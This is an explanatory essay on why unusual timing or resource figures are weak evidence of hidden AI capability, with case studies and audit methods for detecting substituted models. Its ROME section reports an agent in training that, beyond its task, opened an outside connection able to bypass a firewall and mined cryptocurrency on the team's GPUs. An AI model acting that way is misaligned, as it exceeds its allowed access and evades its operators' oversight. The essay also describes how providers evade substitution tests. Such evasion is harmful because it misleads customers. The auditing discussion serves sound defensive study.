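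A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, said the xz backdoor was discovered because someone's login was slow. Freund, who found it, replied in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024) that he hadn't noticed the delay while logging in. He was running small benchmarks and wanted as little other activity on the machine as possible. Login processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the attempts had wrong usernames and failed immediately. A profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, traced much of that time to xz's library but couldn't match it to any named function. Freund then remembered that a memory-checking tool had reported an odd error a few weeks earlier, after some updates.

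Freund's public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), lists the time for a failed login as 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The program requesting the login used the same amount of processor time in both tests, so the extra half-second came from the server.

The delay also depended on how the server program was started. On an older machine, startup took about 0.5 seconds in some conditions and 0.01 seconds in others, including some typical of debugging. Freund thought the backdoor's author had done this to hinder analysis. Ordinary slow software rarely becomes fifty times faster when someone examines it, so this difference was better evidence of intent than the delay itself.

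But a bug could also have caused the delay, so Freund had to read the code to rule that out. The project's release files contained a line missing from its public source code. That line started a series of scripts, which extracted a hidden program from files labelled as test data. Freund then traced a login and saw the server run the hidden program while checking a user's key. The slow step was the program's search through tables of function names in memory, and Freund might never have looked if that search had been faster.

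Freund first thought the problem was limited to Debian, the Linux distribution he was using, but it was in the xz project's own releases. LWN could identify the person responsible only as "Jia Tan". Freund thought someone might have broken into the developer's system, but he considered this less likely because the developer had discussed supposed fixes for the resulting errors on several mailing lists.

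A remote user of a busy cloud service, where trivial requests can take seconds, would probably have ignored the same half-second delay. Freund knew that a failed login should take almost no time, and he could repeat the test and inspect the code.

### ROME and the firewall alerts

A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba also found a problem on its own machines while training ROME, an AI agent that does programming tasks by running commands. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent's successful attempts at tasks. The agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems.

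*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The research team first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

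An intruder exploiting those tools might have left the same pattern. The model's logs were stronger evidence, because they showed that the agent itself had started the tool calls and programs that produced the traffic. Its task instructions didn't include this, and it didn't need to do it to complete the tasks. According to the paper, the agent opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone get around the firewall, and it used some of the team's GPUs for mining.

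The mining took computing power away from training and raised costs, but the researchers say their first signal came from the firewall rather than the training curves. A power meter might not have helped either, because mining keeps a GPU busy much as training does. ROME's speed also would not have revealed the mining. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the model has 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time, and timing its answers would at best have hinted at the active number.

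The account of the incident doesn't say how much computing power the agent diverted, reproduce the logs, or make the agent's reasons clear. The paper calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use, which could mean accidental by-products or steps towards a goal. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests the researchers may have chosen vague words because they don't know. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that "went rogue" and started a side business. The logs, as the paper describes them, show what the agent did but don't establish that it had any such plan.

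### Claude's worse answers in August 2025

Users of Anthropic's Claude had no logs to consult when its answers seemed to get worse in August 2025. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately giving them a weaker model, perhaps to save computing power. Anthropic began to investigate in late August, as complaints became more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blames three separate faults:

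| Fault | Models affected | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September |
| Stray characters and obvious errors in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25–28 August |
| The same | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September |
| The most probable token sometimes went missing | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From late August; Anthropic reversed the change between 4 and 12 September |

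The wrong servers were ones Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. The fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Although the fault was rare, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would need to send only about 44 messages to have a 30% chance of being affected. The chances weren't independent, because the system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server as earlier ones. Some users therefore noticed nothing while others got a long run of poor answers, and it's understandable that they suspected this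 was a policy.

The missing-token fault could have looked even more like deliberate downgrading. Anthropic's software on Google's TPU chips used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable candidates for each token. A bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Batch size usually depends on how busy a service is, so the fault could have made quality vary with demand. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround in the belief that the underlying problem had been fixed.

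Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The stray characters, for example, appeared on Anthropic's own service but not on Amazon's or Google's. A customer who had compared the same model on several platforms could have worked out that the model itself was not the cause.

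A sudden rise in tokens per second along with worse answers would have supported the users' suspicion of a smaller or more heavily quantised model. Constant speed wouldn't have ruled this out, because larger batches could have hidden the gain in speed. The postmortem doesn't report response times. According to the postmortem, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient, so a repair can also change a service's speed slightly.

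Anthropic found the causes by matching complaints to its records of software changes and, for the missing-token fault, by reproducing the bug. The users were right that quality had fallen. Anthropic denies that the drop was deliberate and says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The faults credibly explain the complaints, partly because Anthropic's account is specific and embarrassing to the company. But outsiders can't check whether every bad answer came from one of these faults, or whether the denial is true of other periods.

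Anthropic's accounts also changed as it learned more. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) noted on 9 September that the company's status page described the longest-running fault as having affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, the postmortem put the peak at 16%. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists Opus 3 as affected by the missing-token fault, while the postmortem lists it only as possibly affected. Anthropic could not reproduce that fault on Sonnet 4.

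### Nate's human workers

The New York start-up Nate had an app that was supposed to use AI to fill in the checkout forms of online shops. In a civil complaint against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, the US securities regulator alleges that he told one investor an order took 10 seconds on average (SEC, 2025). According to the complaint, contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were entering the details by hand at the time, which would have taken much longer.

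A timer could have tested the 10-second claim, but potential investors, who had the most reason to test it, were likely to get a misleading result. The SEC says that Saniger gave engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers would complete their orders promptly. He also kept engineers on standby during demonstrations. In June 2022, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Nate sometimes placed other customers' orders hours after they had pressed the button.

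A wait of several hours doesn't prove that people are doing the work, since software can also break down or hold orders in a queue. A very fast order would have been more informative, because few people could complete a checkout form in five seconds. A tester could have learned more by placing many orders at once from accounts that Nate didn't recognise. If 200 workers each need two minutes per order, 1,000 simultaneous orders would take ten minutes. Software that needs 10 seconds per order could finish them all in well under a minute if it had enough machines. The test would have been expensive, because every order buys something.

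A natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 created a backlog of Nate's orders, according to PhilSTAR Life, which quotes the criminal indictment. A customer who connected the delay with the news might have guessed that Nate depended on people there, though a failure at a local data centre could have caused the same delay.

The Information relied on two people with direct knowledge of Nate's practices, not on response time, to expose the company. Saniger had told an investor in 2020 that automation succeeded in 93 to 97% of cases, but the SEC's complaint later cited internal messages, including one from June 2021 in which an employee put the automation rate at "essentially zero". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he used hundreds of contractors and restricted access to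 the internal page that showed the automation rate.

These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless proven guilty. The sources differ on how much of the work was manual. The Information says workers handled a significant portion of orders in 2021, while the SEC says few if any orders went through without them by June of that year. Both could be right, because Nate began using simple automated programs, or "bots", for many orders that autumn.

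### Hunter Alpha's unnamed maker

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026 as a free AI model with no named developer. Many people guessed that it was DeepSeek-V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had not yet released. According to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, interest in V4 was high because DeepSeek's earlier low-cost models had set off a worldwide fall in technology shares.

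LexisNexis' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reports that the chatbot described itself, when Reuters tested it, as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese on data up to May 2025. Models from many Chinese companies would fit this description. A model's statements about itself are also unreliable, since it may be repeating its training text or its developer's instructions.

Reuters reported on the speculation on 18 March in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026). On the same day, Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, revealed that the model was its own. OpenRouter now describes the model, in *Hunter Alpha*, as an early test version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. Together, these leave little doubt that Xiaomi made it.

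Timing could hardly have corrected the guess, because large models from several companies have similar numbers of active parameters. Fingerprinting the answers wouldn't have helped either, because the public had no copy of DeepSeek-V4 to compare them with.

The guess may have had some basis. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* reports that a former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, leads the Xiaomi team. Shared methods might be one reason for any resemblance between the models, but this connection doesn't show that the models were alike.

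### What started and ended each inquiry

| Case | What drew attention | First explanation | Evidence that settled the main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz | Processor use during failed logins | A compromised Debian package | Hidden code in the project's releases |
| ROME | Suspicious network traffic | A misconfiguration or an intruder | Logs of the agent's actions |
| Claude | Poor answers | Deliberate downgrading | Anthropic's records and tests |
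| Nate | Information from insiders | AI, as the company claimed | Insiders' accounts and internal messages (the charges are allegations) |
| Hunter Alpha | An unnamed model | DeepSeek-V4 | Xiaomi's announcement and OpenRouter's label |

Only the xz inquiry began with an odd figure for processor use or timing. The ROME inquiry began with unusual network traffic, if that counts as resource use. In both cases the investigators ran the affected machines, so they could find the code or logs that explained the anomaly. Claude's users could show that its answers had become worse, but only Anthropic had the records to tell whether the cause was a fault or a decision.

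Freund and the ROME team at first favoured explanations that were too narrow. Freund thought the problem was confined to one Linux distribution, and the ROME team didn't initially suspect its own agent. Claude's users and the people who tried Hunter Alpha favoured more dramatic explanations than the ones that emerged. With so few cases, this difference may be chance, but outsiders do have less information to rule out a dramatic explanation.

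These cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how often an odd figure leads to something important. Few people publish a report about a login slowed by a wrong network setting, and undiscovered backdoors go unreported. Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, and that it did so because of the scope and complexity of the problems. A smaller fault might have produced the same complaints from a few users and never been explained publicly.

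## Why an odd figure is weak evidence of hidden capability

When a chatbot answers unusually slowly, or a data centre uses more power than its known customers seem to need, some people suspect that the company is hiding a more capable system. A hidden capability is something a system can do that neither its provider's statements nor the available tests show. People who infer one from an odd figure usually conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a different or larger model is running, that the service does extra computing users can't see, and that the system can do something the tests have missed.

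### What timing and energy could show

A larger model takes longer to generate each token if nothing else changes. A slowdown could therefore mean that a provider has switched to a larger model, but it could also come from a larger batch, an older chip or a congested network. Normal speed doesn't rule out a switch, since OpenAI sells a single model at speeds that differ by a factor of up to 14. An outsider who knows the hardware can at least use its memory bandwidth limit to rule out models too large to run at the observed speed.

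Extra computing is easier to detect if the model does it one token at a time, as it does with hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a request that used 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens. At 100 tokens a second, these would take about 26 seconds. OpenAI reports the number of hidden tokens and charges for them, so a customer can check whether the count explains the wait. If answers regularly take 26 seconds and the bill lists only 200 hidden tokens, about 24 seconds remain unexplained. The cause could be a queue or reasoning that the provider hasn't reported.

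Extra computation hardly affects response time if it runs in parallel. A provider could have a model write eight answers at once and return the best one. This would use more energy, but only the operator could meter that energy. Someone watching the power draw of the whole site couldn't separate it from training runs and other customers' work.

Neither a larger model nor extra computing implies an ability that tests have missed. Llama 3.3, for example, outscored the original GPT-4, although analysts believed GPT-4 was many times larger. Extra computing may come from a safety filter, which restricts what the service will do. An untested ability may also take no extra time. A model that can translate a language nobody has tested it on will produce the translation as quickly as any other text of the same length.

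### How much one slowdown should change a belief

The weight of an observation depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of services secretly run a larger model than they advertise, and that a tester would see a slowdown in 60% of those services and 20% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so seeing a slowdown raises the odds of a hidden larger model from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%.

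Counting services gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 services, 100 run a hidden larger model, and 60 of those are slow. Of the other 9,900 services, 1,980 are slow. The tester therefore finds 2,040 slow services, and only 60 of them, or 2.9%, run a hidden larger model.

The probability of an untested ability is lower still. If one in three hidden models could do something that tests had missed, a slow service would have about a 1% chance of having a hidden model with such an ability. The tester would need a likelihood ratio of 99 just to reach even odds that there is a hidden model.

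Real timing evidence can be much weaker than in the example. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send requests. They tested eight models on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions, matched 11 of the 24 to a model other than the advertised one.

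The researchers also measured how much response times varied. According to their tables, six of the 11 endpoints with the wrong fingerprint and six of the 13 with the right one varied more than twice as much as the official service in at least one of two sets of questions. The likelihood ratio is 55% ÷ 46%, or about 1.2, so this much variation would raise a 1% probability of a wrong fingerprint to about 1.2%. The sample is small and some fingerprint results may be mistaken, so the true ratio could be higher. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues warn that differences in latency don't identify the cause or the model behind an endpoint.

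### One alarm among many measurements

Testers rarely look at a single figure. They may time the first token and the later ones, at several prompt lengths and at different hours, and then estimate energy as well. Suppose, again for illustration, that a tester follows 20 independent measures and that each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

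If the tester then publishes the one alarm without mentioning the other 19 measures, an ordinary result looks like a discovery.

Real measures are correlated. A busy evening can delay the first token, slow the rest of the answer and lengthen the queue for long prompts. The correlation makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than 64%, but false alarms then come in groups and seem to confirm one another.

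The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.25% for each test, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing*, dividing their 1% threshold by three when they compared some services' answers on three sets of prompts. However, a stricter threshold also misses more real differences.

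Repeated checks over time cause the same problem. Someone who tests an unchanged service once a day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that uses e-values to avoid this. An e-value can work as a running score that starts at 1. If nothing has changed, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks.

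Nobody can correct for the number of tests the public runs. If 10,000 customers of an unchanged service each ran one test at the 5% level, about 500 would get a false alarm. Those 500 would have more reason to post their results than the other 9,500.

### The case for taking a surplus seriously

A good argument for taking odd figures seriously is that running a larger model or generating hidden reasoning takes time, energy or both, so a hidden system should leave some trace in the figures. Capability tests find only the abilities testers thought to look for, but unexplained resource use can draw attention to something nobody imagined. Andres Freund, for example, found the xz backdoor after noticing the software's processor use, though he wasn't looking for one.

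More computing also often produces better answers. In the shadow-API audit, all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the model's fingerprint but answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers had switched off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the same model was more than twice as accurate when it did more hidden computing.

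Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve a model's accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which it can reduce accuracy. One task told a model that it had two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, then asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

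By contrast, OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning when the distraction was computer code and the researchers set the reasoning level. On logic puzzles, o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also did better at higher reasoning levels, but when it chose its own length, its longer attempts were less accurate than its shorter ones. Length may not have caused those errors, since a model may also write more when it tries to correct a mistake.

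Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to make reasoning fail, so the results don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to distract.

Computing without any visible reasoning has even less consistent effects. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports gains of up to 13 percentage points on simple synthetic tasks, no gain or a loss on others, and lower performance overall than with ordinary written reasoning.

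If hidden computing improves a service, the improvement should appear in its answers, so a tester who finds extra delay can check whether accuracy rises with it. This check would miss an improvement that appears only on requests nobody has tested, so extra delay that persists after the tester has controlled for prompt length, load and region still deserves an investigation. Even a 3% chance of a dangerous hidden ability might justify investigating if a regulator could settle the question by asking for a week of logs.

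### When an anomaly becomes strong

Repeating a measurement helps to rule out chance, but five slowdowns on one service are seldom independent. A service with old chips will be slow every time, so the fifth measurement may add almost nothing to the first. It would therefore usually be wrong to multiply the example's likelihood ratio of 3 across all five slowdowns, which would give 3⁵ = 243 and raise the probability from 1% to 71%.

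An odd figure is stronger evidence if it was predicted in advance, because the tester can't then choose an explanation to fit the result. *PathMark* (2026) describes a hidden mark that a developer can put in a mixture-of-experts model to recognise stolen copies. The mark sends tokens to one chosen expert in certain layers, while the experts on other chips stay idle. The extra delay rose from 8% with four marked layers to 19.1% with twelve. A developer who suspects that a service is running a stolen copy therefore knows how much extra delay to look for. *PathMark* describes this timing check as exploratory, and whether it works depends on how the service spreads the experts over its chips.

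Other causes should also be unlikely to produce the same observation. The cache audit by Gu and colleagues met all three conditions. They took many repeated measurements, predicted the speedup in advance and used prompts that nobody else was likely to have sent. They reported a cache only when the probability of getting such a result by chance was below one in 100 million.

That tiny probability accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the experiment. Suppose the test detects 60% of caches, and there is one chance in a thousand that a programming error would produce the same pattern. The likelihood ratio is then about 600, not 60 million. A 1% prior probability of a cache would still rise to about 86%. The result would be good evidence of a cache but no evidence of an unknown ability.

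Even when a timing test is strong, other evidence is often better. *KeyPooling* (2026), which examines cache sharing among customers of services that relay requests, relies mainly on the number of cached tokens the provider reports, so network delays don't affect its main experiment.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

The most direct outside test of whether a service runs the advertised model is to compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, does this with a simple measure of similarity, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The difference between the service and the reference is:

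difference = similarity within the reference's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model with the same settings, the measured difference between them should be close to zero. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the difference each time.

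The researchers tried the method on copies they had quantised or watermarked, with ten answers to each of 25 prompts. The median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit parameters from 32-bit ones. It detected every substitution of one model for another except within the Llama family, where its power to tell Llama 3.1 8B from 70B, for instance, was 75%.

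In the summer of 2024, researchers audited 31 endpoints that served Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's released versions. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original's, which a change in settings could have caused, so the difference doesn't show that Perplexity had substituted another model.

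A provider can evade the test by substituting the model only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the 8-bit version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. Other methods also failed to detect 8-bit versions. Classifiers used to distinguish them from the originals by their text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, in its original form and 77.8% at 8 bits.

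Honest providers can also cause false alarms, because their settings change a model's answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes an audit called IRIS, which tries to tell models apart by patterns in the random numbers and strings they produce on request. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which the paper attributes to quantisation and differences in low-level software. The differences were real, but a customer who took them as proof of another model would have been wrong.

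*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for legitimate differences in settings. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Most changes in settings raise or lower the surprise of all the answers, so the method first adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the answers that remain very surprising. It sets the alarm threshold by running the genuine model with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. These have to include penalties for repeating words, because without them the audit would have flagged the model developer's own service.

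The company fixed the thresholds before scoring any of the services' answers. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of the answers came from another model, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests, while an adapted version of Model Equality Testing detected none of the substitutions it was tried on. But API-TAIL rarely detected one substitute, an older release of the same size running on its developer's platform. With ordinary user settings, it detected this model 0% of the time when the model supplied 10% of the answers and 7% of the time when it supplied 25%. The company was testing its own method, so an independent trial would be useful.

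The likelihood ratios of these tests can be compared with that of variable latency. The last column again assumes a starting probability of 1%.

| Evidence of a different model | Seen if the model is different | Seen if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly variable latency on shadow APIs | 55% | 46% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| API-TAIL, Gemma model, 10% substituted | 100% | 6.9% | 14 | 13% |
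| Model Equality Testing, controlled trial | 81% | 4.7% | 17 | 15% |
| LLMmap, controlled trial | 95% | 3% | 32 | 24% |
| API-TAIL, Qwen model, 10% substituted | 69% | 0.2% | about 350 | 78% |

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the two controlled trials on six endpoints they had set up with known models. The API-TAIL rows use ordinary user settings, the main substitute for each model, and the honest endpoint with the most false alarms. All the output tests do far better than latency, but if the initial probability of substitution is 1%, an honest provider is still the more likely explanation for an alarm from most of them. The probability of substitution after an alarm is higher in a market where substitution is common. If 30% of endpoints ran the wrong model, an LLMmap alarm would raise that probability to 93%.

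A fingerprint match can be doubtful. LLMmap matched two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but on a difficult mathematics competition these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A 9-billion-parameter model should trail by much more. The more likely explanation seems to be that the fingerprint was wrong or that the resellers used more than one model, though Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a substitute may keep up with the advertised model on standard tests.

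A hidden model is harder to detect when its original developer runs it. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, has a trusted copy of GPT-5 to compare with OpenAI's service, so outsiders can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap method for this, B3IT, which uses evenly balanced prompts. Wimbauer and colleagues used similar prompts to identify chips. But a change in the answers could come from retraining, quantisation or new background instructions, so detecting it doesn't show that the model is larger or more capable.

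The comparison could be stricter with the provider's help. Models usually sample at random from the likely tokens, and a number called a seed determines the result. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if the provider and the tester use the same seed, a trusted copy of the model should produce nearly the same answer, token by token. This makes it much harder for a provider to substitute something similar without being detected.

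### Testing the ability and checking the records

The direct way to test for an ability is to give the system a task that requires it. If the system solves new problems that the advertised model can't, and nobody is helping it, it has the ability, whatever its speed. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail ten times in a row 82% of the time, but given 100 attempts it would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The time per attempt wouldn't show that the model had this ability.

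A thorough evaluation therefore includes many attempts and different instructions, with and without tools such as a web browser. Gema and colleagues also recommend testing models at a range of reasoning lengths, because some failures appear only when a model reasons for longer. Even so, no set of tests can cover every ability. Testers can report that they didn't find an ability and how hard they looked for it.

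The provider's logs are better evidence of the model's identity and any extra computing than outside measurements are. They can record which model handled a request, how many tokens it generated and which tools it used. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only the ordinary user interface and have no control over internal logging. Auditors would also have to trust that the logs were complete.

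*CoIn* (2025) proposes a partial check on hidden reasoning. The provider commits to a coded record of the hidden tokens, and an independent auditor checks samples of it without reading the whole text. In experiments, this caught inflated token counts up to 94.7% of the time. But it is meant to catch providers that bill for reasoning they didn't do. A provider hiding a capability would want to leave reasoning off the record, and the check would probably miss tokens the provider never declared.

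Attestation can make the provider's account of its model harder to fake. Some recent NVIDIA chips can run a model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The chip signs a statement of which software and parameters it has loaded, and a customer can compare this with the published version. Cai and colleagues consider attestation the most robust defence against substitution, but the provider has to adopt it and the customer has to trust the chip's maker. For a closed model, someone trusted also has to confirm which parameters are genuine. Attestation can then show that the advertised model is running, but it can't show everything the model can do.

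The protection also slows inference slightly. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100, it increased the time to first token from 65 to 71 milliseconds for a single request, and from 68 to 79 with 64 requests at once. A provider that adopted attestation to prove its honesty could therefore see a lasting, repeatable increase of 9 to 16% in time to first token without changing the model.
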